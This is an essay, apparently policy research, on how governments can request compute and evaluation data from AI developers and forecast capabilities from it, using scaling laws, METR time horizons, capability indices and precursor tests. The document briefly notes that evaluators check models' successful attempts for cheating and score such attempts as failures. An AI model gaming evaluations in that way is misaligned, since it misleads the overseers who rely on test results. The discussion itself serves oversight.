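| Kind of work | Further details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started |
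| Inference for customers | Customer's key, model, tokens, transcript, and whether the company trains on the results |
| Internal inference | User's key, model, tokens, transcript, and any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, tokens, transcript, and the work it is checking |

The company would not log transcripts for customers whose data it has agreed not to keep. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and publish the conversion rates. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into categories. In Dean and Larsen's example, the result is:

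- 64% on research and development that improves capabilities
- 19% on serving customers, and another 2% on customer use that the company goes on to train on
- 4% on classifiers that look for misuse
- 4% on other research and development
- 7% idle, which includes spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use

They suggest publishing such figures every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the "other research" category, so that readers can judge whether the company classified its projects fairly.

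The 64% figure is too coarse for forecasting because it combines pretraining, reinforcement learning, data generation and experiments, which IFP would separate. Dean and Larsen also count the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning as internal inference, along with coding by AI agents. An official who took "internal inference" to mean staff using a chatbot would therefore overlook a large part of training.

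Percentages can mislead when they are shares of different totals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measurements that would help the public follow AI development. The company's own estimate, reported by EconoTimes in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), covered the week of 13 to 20 July. That 6% is a share of research compute, whereas the 4% for non-capabilities research in Dean and Larsen's example is a share of all compute. Measured against research compute, their 4% is also about 6%. Quarterly averages are better than a single week's figure for following a trend, because a large training run may start or finish at any time.

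The hardest part is deciding which research improves capabilities. Work on making a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also makes the model more useful for work. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, and concede that they have no precise definition. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that experts would apply consistently and that companies couldn't escape by describing their work differently. They note that counting everything an AI company does would meet both requirements but leave no room for safety research or serving customers. In doubtful cases, they would rather count too much than too little.

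That preference also suits forecasters. If a company always classes a tenth too much of its work as capabilities research, the trend is still correct. A change in the definition would distort the trend, so the company should recalculate the previous period's figures whenever it makes one.

The split would also show growth in the compute a company uses for inference. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that developers may improve results by using more computation each time a model answers, which could undermine rules based on training compute. In that case, a company's training totals would stay flat while its models kept improving.

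### Clusters, chip orders and planned runs

To forecast models that don't exist yet, an official needs to know how much compute a company has used, what hardware it will have, and what it plans to do with that hardware. Epoch AI, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, expects larger build-outs to take longer from start to finish. Companies would then have to commit to the largest projects furthest in advance, which would give governments earlier warning.

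The request should cover all the chips a company can use, whether or not it owns them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates use from ownership because some developers mostly rent from cloud providers. Capacity also changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. When spending quadruples each year, a figure is almost 30% too low after three months, so an annual report would be badly out of date for most of the year.

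For each cluster, the official should ask for the number and type of chips, the date they will be ready and how many can work together on one training run. Chips spread across several sites may be fine for serving customers but too poorly connected to train a single model. For chip orders, the official should ask for delivery dates and whether the order is firm, since an option to buy is much weaker evidence than a signed contract.

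An official can use these answers to estimate the most compute the developer could use to train its next model. Suppose Halden expects a cluster of 400,000 chips in March, each capable of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation for 120 days, the largest possible run would be about 4.1 × 10^27 FLOP, about 13 times its last pretraining run. Halden may use only a fraction of the cluster, so the official also needs the run's planned start date and compute budget. If Halden plans a run of 10^27 FLOP, the forecaster can use that as the central estimate and 4.1 × 10^27 as the upper limit.

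### A model request

The following wording asks for itemised figures and leaves the adding up to the government.

> **For each frontier model you have planned, started, finished or abandoned in the past year:**
>
> 1. Report compute in FLOP separately for pretraining, reinforcement learning, other post-training, generating training data, and experiments for this model. Include discarded attempts and data. Count all operations equally, whatever the number format, and leave out calculations repeated only to save memory.
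> 2. For each training stage, give the number and type of chips, the dates, the peak speed in the number format you used, and the average utilisation. Explain how you measured utilisation.
> 3. Give the total parameters, the parameters used per token, the tokens processed (counting repeats) and the usual context length during training. For reinforcement learning, give the tokens generated and the tokens trained on. Explain any difference of more than 10% between the hardware-based and architecture-based compute counts.
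> 4. Name any model whose weights you started from or whose outputs you trained on. Give its training compute if you know it, but do not add this to your own figures.
>
> **For the company, each quarter:**
>
> 5. Report total compute in H100-equivalent hours, owned and rented, and give your conversion rates. Divide the total among pretraining, reinforcement learning (including the model's attempts), other post-training, data generation, capability experiments, safety research, other internal use, serving customers, misuse monitoring and idle time. Put each job in one category. Do not class research as safety research if it might improve capabilities. If you change a definition, recalculate the previous quarter.
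> 6. For the next 24 months, list each cluster you expect to use, with its chips, its readiness date and the largest number of chips available for one run. List chip orders with delivery dates, and mark which are firm.
> 7. For each planned run, give the expected start and end dates and low, central and high estimates of its compute. Tell us within two weeks if a date moves by more than a month or the central estimate changes by more than 25%.

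## Forecasting capability from compute

Forecasters usually predict a model's capabilities from its training compute in two steps. They use compute to predict the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and then use the loss to predict its test scores. The second step is less reliable, so an official who knows only a model's training compute can predict fairly well how good it will be at guessing the next word, but not whether it will be able to break into a computer network.

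### From compute to loss

A model's loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 25%, the loss is −ln(0.25), or about 1.39. At 50%, it is 0.69. Developers average this over a large amount of text. As Lourie, Cho and colleagues explain in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), the most widely used formula for the average has three parts:

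> L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model could remove, because even a perfect predictor can't know which word a writer will choose next. The developer finds the other constants by training small models and fitting the formula to their losses. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer that always divides its compute between parameters and data in the best way gets a simpler formula:

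> L = E + K / C^g, where g = ab / (a + b)

If a and b are both 0.3, g is 0.15, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the loss above E.

Kaplan and colleagues (2020) showed that the loss of language models fell predictably as compute increased over many orders of magnitude. They also concluded that developers should use extra compute mostly to add parameters, so developers trained GPT-3 and other early models on too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, so that 100 times the compute allows ten times as much of each. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as how each team counted parameters and tuned its small models.

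Tuning means choosing settings, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step, before training starts. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used it to predict models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not fit a usable formula. With 64 they could see the pattern but predicted poorly, and they got an accurate law only with 256. They also found that fits to separate batches of 128 runs agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because their estimates of E differed. A developer that tunes its small models carelessly may therefore produce a forecast that looks precise but is wrong.

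### From loss to test scores

One common formula for the second step is an S-shaped curve:

> score = b + h / (1 + e^(k(L − M)))

Here b is the score a model would get by guessing, b + h is the highest possible score, M is the loss at which a model's score is halfway between the two, and k sets how steeply the score rises as loss falls. If all of a developer's small models score near b, their scores provide almost no information about the loss at which scores will start to rise.

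Tests with many steps are especially likely to show no progress and then a sudden jump, even when a model improves steadily at each step. Suppose a hacking test requires ten equally hard steps in a row. A model that succeeds at each step half the time completes the test about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it completes 11% of attempts, and at 95% it completes 60%.

Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, which is that their scoring weakens the correlation between compute and performance. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured this correlation for each question in twelve benchmarks, using five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of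 the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they compared the correct answer only with the other listed answers. Marking each question right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

This happens because a score also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. A small model might give the correct answer a probability of 5% and the most tempting wrong answer 4%, while a larger model might give them 10% and 12%. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer, but it gets wrong a question that the small model got right. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to predict the probability of every listed answer.

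Failures of this kind are common. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the rest, as loss improved, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up also affected the trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

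Loss figures from different companies are even less useful. According to Lourie, Cho and colleagues, models with equal loss have equal abilities only if they trained on the same data. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text. That ranking had a correlation of only 0.36 with the models' ranking on hard reasoning tests, where 1 would mean the same order. A ranking that combined measurements of how well each model predicted an expert's written solution, token by token, had a correlation of 0.81.

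### How well forecasts have done

In the best-known early demonstration, OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. It also noted that performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale, even though the average improved smoothly.

Some researchers have since skipped loss and predicted scores directly from compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used this formula, in which Q is the share of answers that are correct:

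> −ln(Q) = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted Q so that guessing counted as zero. They trained 130 models, fitted the formula to those with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The direct formula was off by 2.0% of the true score on average, and two-step forecasts by 6.4% to 6.7%. The two-step curves often fitted the known results better but predicted new ones worse, because errors in the predicted loss carried over into the predicted score. The direct formula was less accurate on harder tests, with errors of 9.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 13.4% on LBPP, a programming test.

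Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far ahead such a formula can forecast. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose sizes and saved training stages span about five orders of magnitude of compute. They tried to predict the largest model's pass rate on GSM8K, the share of problems it would solve. That model was trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The forecasts became reliable once they included models with at least a hundredth of that compute, and the error then settled at about 10% of −ln(pass rate). With only smaller models, both the forecasts and the fitted constants were unreliable.

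Two-step forecasts can also succeed. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) fitted their formulas to small models and then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the compute of the largest model in the fit. They predicted a score of 0.384 on CORE, which combines many standard benchmarks, and the model scored 0.387.

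All these successes came from researchers who knew how the small models were built and used nearly the same method and data for the large one. They also averaged over many questions, and Krajewski and colleagues fitted only models that scored at least five percentage points better than guessing. The 46 tasks that Lourie, Hu and Cho examined included many on which small models had not reached that threshold. A developer is therefore well placed to forecast its own next model, but a government that applies someone else's formula to a reported compute total is not.

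*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model can do with a given amount of pretraining compute, whoever builds it, which is closer to what a government would ask. For each level of compute, it estimates the score that only one in fifty models would beat, using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. For 10^24 FLOP, that score was 42% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions.

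Pretraining compute can be used to estimate an upper limit on a model's benchmark score, set so that 98% of models score below it. On four of six benchmarks, limits estimated from older models still held for newer ones, with the share of newer models below the limit within two percentage points of 98%. The limit for maths kept rising. This test compared old and new models with similar compute, so it gives little evidence about models larger than any yet built. But when officials know an open-weight model's pretraining compute and little else, they can use the limit as a rough upper bound on its scores.

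### A worked example

Suppose that Halden, the fictional company from the compute example, trained an earlier model with 10^25 FLOP, and that model solved 20% of a set of hard programming tasks. Halden pretrained its new model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 30 times as much. The forecaster uses the direct formula and assumes that α is 0.2.

For the old model, −ln(0.20) is 1.61. Multiplying this by 30^(−0.2), which is 0.51, gives 0.82 for the new model. Since e^(−0.82) is about 0.44, the new model is forecast to solve about 44% of the tasks.

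The result depends heavily on α and on whether Halden has found better methods since the old model. Tripling efficiency has the same effect in the formula as tripling compute.

| α | Same methods | Methods 3 times as efficient | Methods 10 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 38% | 44% | 50% |
| 0.20 | 44% | 52% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 59% | 68% |

The 44% forecast also depends on other assumptions. It falls to 40% if a fifth of the tasks are faulty and no model can solve them. It rises to 53% if the forecaster compares Halden's broadest compute total, which includes the teacher model and abandoned work, with a pretraining-only figure for the old model.

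Halden could help a great deal by also reporting the score of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP using the old methods. If that model solved 10% of the tasks, α would be about 0.15. A score of 8% would imply 0.20, and 6% would imply 0.25. These scores would be hard to distinguish on a test with 500 tasks, because chance alone would often move the score by a percentage point or more. The forecaster therefore needs results from several small models, and either many tasks or many attempts at each task.

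### Effective compute and better methods

Researchers use effective compute to put better methods and more computation on the same scale. If Halden's new methods need a third of the compute its old ones needed for the same result, its 3 × 10^26 FLOP of actual compute counts as 9 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If methods also became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow about fifteenfold a year.

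The rate at which methods improve, often called algorithmic progress, is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) collects published estimates for pretraining that range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author, Anson Ho, estimates about ten times a year for all training, with an 80% chance that the figure is between two and 50. In the Halden example with α at 0.2, one year of progress within Ho's range would put the forecast between 49% and 69%.

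Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated growth of about 3.5-fold a year from METR's time horizons, which have the advantage of including post-training. But it based the effect of compute on time horizon on only two model families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability has fallen.

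Companies that are behind can catch up faster than the best models improve, because they can train on the outputs of stronger models, which the leading company can't do. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from, with about 3% of that model's training compute. Catch-up estimates therefore suit a cyber agency that wants to know when an open-weight developer will match OpenAI, but they would exaggerate how fast OpenAI itself will advance.

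Estimates of effective compute also rely on the assumption that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but some methods save more as models grow. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern Transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating these results to 10^23 FLOP, across at least five orders of magnitude, gives a gain of over 20,000 times. The method that Chen and colleagues tested cut compute by a factor of 1.6 at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and they project a factor of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP.

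If this pattern is general, much of what looks like steady invention has come from using a few inventions at ever larger scale. Efficiency would then improve more slowly when compute stopped growing, and a forecaster who assumed a constant tenfold gain each year would overestimate progress. Ho thinks better data also explains much of the gain, partly because capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

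The gain also varies by skill, so no single efficiency figure can describe it. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach at the start and end of the period their data covers. The score rose from 3% to 94% on hard maths, but from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

For several years, pretraining compute was a reasonable stand-in for all training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to use much more reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with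 a tenth of the pretraining compute.

It illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would produce an equally capable model. A forecaster looking at total compute would expect the cheaper model to be far worse.

Training compute can be a misleading guide to a model's capabilities. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI also found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

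Pretraining still worked. In the newsletter post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow estimated the effect of pretraining compute from eight of Meta's Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that trend implied. OpenAI's problem was that other developers had found a cheaper way to improve their models. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI said OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

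Developers can't keep getting large gains from reinforcement learning while total compute stays flat, because scaling it up adds little to the total only while it is a small share. For this reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. An official who sees reinforcement learning's share of compute rise from 1% to 50% should expect these gains to be nearly over, unless the developer has a large new cluster on the way.

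The effect also depends on the skill. Zhang and colleagues found that models with only pretraining came close to the upper limit on tests of knowledge, but fell well short of it in maths and in following instructions. Pretraining compute therefore predicts a model's knowledge better than its ability to solve long problems. Hacking a network is probably more like maths, because the model has to work through many steps and a program can check whether it succeeded.

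Developers and users can also use more compute each time they run a model, by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. Repeated attempts are little help to someone who can't recognise the right answer, but an attacker can easily tell when a break-in has worked.

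Allowing more attempts changes the scaling law as well as the score. In the Pythia experiments, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that α rose from about 0.12 with one attempt to 0.375 with 10,000. With one attempt, their fitted formula had a ceiling of about 14%, however much compute went into training. With 100 attempts or more, the ceiling disappeared. A forecaster who took the one-attempt ceiling as a limit on all language models would have been badly wrong, because later models with better data and post-training solve nearly all such problems.

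### Numbers that make a compute total useful

Results from smaller models built in the same way are the most valuable addition to a compute total. The official should ask for results from at least four, the largest using at least a hundredth of the planned model's compute. For each, the developer should give the compute, the loss on a fixed set of text, the scores on the tests that matter to the government, and how many combinations of settings it tried. The developer should include models that scored no better than guessing, because leaving them out would make progress look smoother than it was.

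If all the small models fail a test, the official can ask how much probability they assign to a solution written by an expert. Patel and colleagues used such measurements from early in a model's training to forecast its accuracy at 18 times the compute, with roughly half the error of other methods. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues found that the relation between these probabilities and the pass rate stayed stable across about five orders of magnitude of compute, although their final forecasts were no more accurate than those from compute alone. The government could supply the expert solutions for a secret test, but it would then have to keep them out of training data.

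To measure efficiency gains, the official should ask how much compute the developer's previous methods would have needed to match the new ones on a named test. The developer should measure this at two or more scales, so that a forecaster can see whether the gain grows with scale. It should report separately any gain that came from new data or from another model's outputs. Developers compare methods this way before they commit to a large training run, so they will often have this figure for loss, though less often for a particular skill.

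Finally, the forecaster needs to know how much compute the developer used for each stage of training, and how the model scored on tests at the end of pretraining and at several points during reinforcement learning. If the scores are still climbing when reinforcement learning stops, the developer can probably improve the model quickly without pretraining a new one. The developer should report the number of attempts and the amount of reasoning allowed for each score, and ideally repeat the test with ten times the allowance.

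If a developer will provide only one of these, the small-model results are the most useful for a model that has not started training. For a model that has finished pretraining, compute and scores by stage are more useful, because the main remaining uncertainty is how much post-training will add.

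## Asking for evaluation results and extending their trends

A published score is hard to use in a forecast on its own. If the fictional company Halden announces that its new model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, a forecaster also needs to know several things that Halden's staff already know: how many tasks there were, how many attempts the model had at each, whether Halden published the best of several results, and how its previous model did under the same conditions.

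### What a return should contain

The official should name a handful of evaluations tied to the government's decisions, since no developer could report every test it runs in this much detail. For those evaluations, the request could read:

> **For each frontier model you have trained or are training, whether or not you plan to release it:**
>
> 1. Report every run of the listed evaluations, including repeated and unpublished runs, with its date and model version.
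> 2. Give the number of tasks, the attempts per task, the result on each task and a 95% confidence interval for the score.
> 3. Describe the tools, prompts and extra training you used, and any safeguards that were switched on. Give the tokens, time and money allowed per attempt, and the staff time you spent improving the result.
> 4. Report results at the end of pretraining and at regular points during reinforcement learning.
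> 5. Report results under the same conditions for smaller models built with the same methods, and for your best public model.
> 6. Say how you checked successful attempts for cheating, and give the score with cheating counted as failure.
> 7. Keep the saved versions of the model from item 4 for two years.

Item 1 guards against selective reporting, which can mislead even when every published number is true. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and the company runs the test five times and publishes the best result, the published score will be about 56% on average. If the company published the result of its first run last year, for a model of the same ability, a forecaster will on average see six points of progress when there was none.

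Small tests give very uncertain results. A model that solves a cyber range in five of ten runs could have a true success rate from about 24% to 76%. With 50 successes in 100 runs, the range would narrow to between 40% and 60%. Repeating a task reduces this uncertainty less than adding new tasks does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

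Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training. Suppose Halden's older model scored 40% with $5 spent per task, and its newer model scored 60% with $500 spent per task. Much of the gain may have come from the extra spending, so the forecaster needs both models' scores at both spending levels. The cost also matters to a cyber agency because few criminals can afford $500 an attempt, but many could if it fell to $5.

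Results from during training show when a model first had an ability and whether it was still improving when training stopped.

Comparing a model with its smaller sister models shows how much of an ability depends on size when the methods stay much the same. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts GPT-5 at 150, GPT-5 mini at 142 and GPT-5 nano at 139. Governments need the test settings to interpret even this comparison, because the nano result came from a higher reasoning setting than the other two. The developer should also say whether the small models learned from the large one's outputs. If they did, their scores are a poor guide to what a developer without the large model could build.

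The last gap in public evidence is the lack of results for unreleased models. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, internal models with a six-week lead can complete tasks about 27% longer than public models can, and those with a six-month lead can complete tasks 2.8 times as long. METR publishes these task lengths, or time horizons, only for public models. A forecaster who extends its trend without knowing the lead is therefore forecasting the capabilities of public models, which may be well behind those of the models companies have internally.

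### Time horizons

METR's measurements are the best-known way of turning test results into a trend. Its staff pay skilled professionals to attempt software tasks, and for most tasks they take the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. They give each model six attempts at every task, review suspicious runs for cheating, and fit a curve relating success to task length. One way of writing the curve is:

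> chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If H is four hours and k is 1, the model will complete 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. These lengths are the time a human would take, and the model usually works several times faster.

METR then plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days if the trend starts in 2023, and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records that by October 2026, METR's fit from 2023 onward gave a doubling time of about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. METR updated its plot again in November with much longer and more open-ended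 tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continued exponential growth for some capabilities and puts the original plot's doubling time at four months.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of doubling time. The table shows how long models would take to go from a horizon of ten hours to one of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work.

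| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Horizon after 12 months | Time to reach 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 33 hours | 28 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 80 hours | 16 months |
| 3 months | 16 times | 160 hours | 12 months |

Over one year, though, uncertainty about the starting point can matter more than uncertainty about the doubling time. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 12 times the bottom, which is equivalent to almost 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the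 horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

Forecasts from this trend have also been too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year. The longest METR had measured at the time was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) acknowledged that Opus 4.6 had reached roughly 12 hours in February, and no longer thought it plausible that models would still fail half of 24-hour tasks by December. Cotra had started from the long-run trend and adjusted upward for signs of faster growth, but not by enough.

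Extending the fast trend also has problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them about two. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons rose through most of this easier range between GPT-4, with a horizon of under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of an hour. A forecaster should check whether the trend looks the same when fitted only to models with horizons above 30 minutes.

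Test horizons also overstate what models can do in ordinary work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that models do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Forecasters shouldn't use these ratios to convert test horizons into horizons for real work, because the ratios reflect any error in the extrapolation as well as the messiness of real work. But the gap gives governments good reason to ask developers for success rates on internal work alongside test results.

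For the cyber agency, four months is a reasonable central estimate of the doubling time, because a program can check whether a break-in succeeded. Someone forecasting management or policy work should assume slower progress. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

### Combined indices

A time horizon requires a set of tasks that people have also attempted. An index can use almost any benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 of them using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the research behind the index, puts the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. For each model and benchmark, the expected score is:

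> score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%.

Suppose an easy test and a hard one both have s equal to 1, and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. Model X takes only the easy test and scores 73%, so its capability is 1. Model Y scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one, so its capability and the hard test's difficulty are both 2. Model Z takes only the hard test and scores 73%, so its capability is 3. X and Z have not taken the same test, but they are now both placed on the same scale, and Z is expected to score 95% on the easy test. Epoch AI fits hundreds of such comparisons at once and estimates the uncertainty in the results. It then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and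 GPT-5 at 150.

A forecaster can extend the trend in C and convert the projected value back into an expected score. Model Z would score 12% on a new test with a difficulty of 5. If the best models improve by one unit a year, they will score 27% after a year. If they improve by two units a year, they will score 50%.

Some developers may already be improving at that faster rate. METR studied Anthropic from the inside in October 2026. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In the example, that range would put next year's score between 33% and 73%.

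The index is weaker when the ability that matters differs from the ones most benchmarks measure, because models improve unevenly and a single number hides this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically, and cautioned that progress in other skills may not have sped up. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries to solve this by giving each model four ability scores instead of one. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection, that nobody has a scale on which one more point always means the same amount of extra capability. A straight line on the index is therefore no more natural a forecast than a straight line on any other scale. The official should compare forecasts from the index, from time horizons and from the test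 named in the government's question, and treat a large disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

Companies can keep their own indices. Anthropic's draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, but its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's because too few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks. In the example, the comparison was possible because Model Y had results on both tests. An official who receives an internal index should therefore ask the company to run several well-known public models, old and new, on its internal benchmarks.

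### Early-warning tests

Both methods forecast gradual growth. A complementary approach is to look for simpler abilities that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, call these precursory capabilities and propose sorting them into zones by how close they are to a "red line", a level of risk that would be unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Developers would report a precursory capability to a government AI safety institute as soon as they found it in internal tests. The institute would protect the information more strictly as models moved closer to a red line, and warn its counterparts abroad.

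For the cyber agency, the steps towards breaking into a hardened network might be finding a known flaw in a program, finding an unknown one, writing code that exploits a flaw, and moving from one computer to the next without being noticed. The agency could ask developers to report when any model first completes a step in one out of ten attempts, and again when it succeeds in half of its attempts.

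Pistillo and Stix were responding to developers' delays in sharing such information. Their example is GPT-4o, which became available in May 2024, almost three months before OpenAI published its system card.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, explain what has to be true for early warnings to work. The dangerous ability must depend on the precursor, the testers must bring out the precursor if the model has it, and the precursor must appear long enough before the dangerous ability for someone to notice and act. The first assumption might fail if, for example, testers look for skill at finding software flaws, but the model can get into a network by tricking an employee. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently justify these assumptions rigorously, and that developers should have to state them and submit their reasons to outside experts.

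Suppose a dangerous ability usually appears four months after its precursor, and a company tests every three months. In the worst case, the precursor appears the day after a test, so the next test begins only about a month before the dangerous ability appears. METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its own evaluation, so the government might get two or three weeks' notice. Monthly testing would give it more than two months. The company should also test whenever a model has used, say, twice as much compute for reinforcement learning as at the last test, because fast training can make the dangerous ability appear sooner.

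An observed precursor is good evidence that the danger is closer, but its absence is only weak evidence that the danger is far away.

### Tests that become too easy

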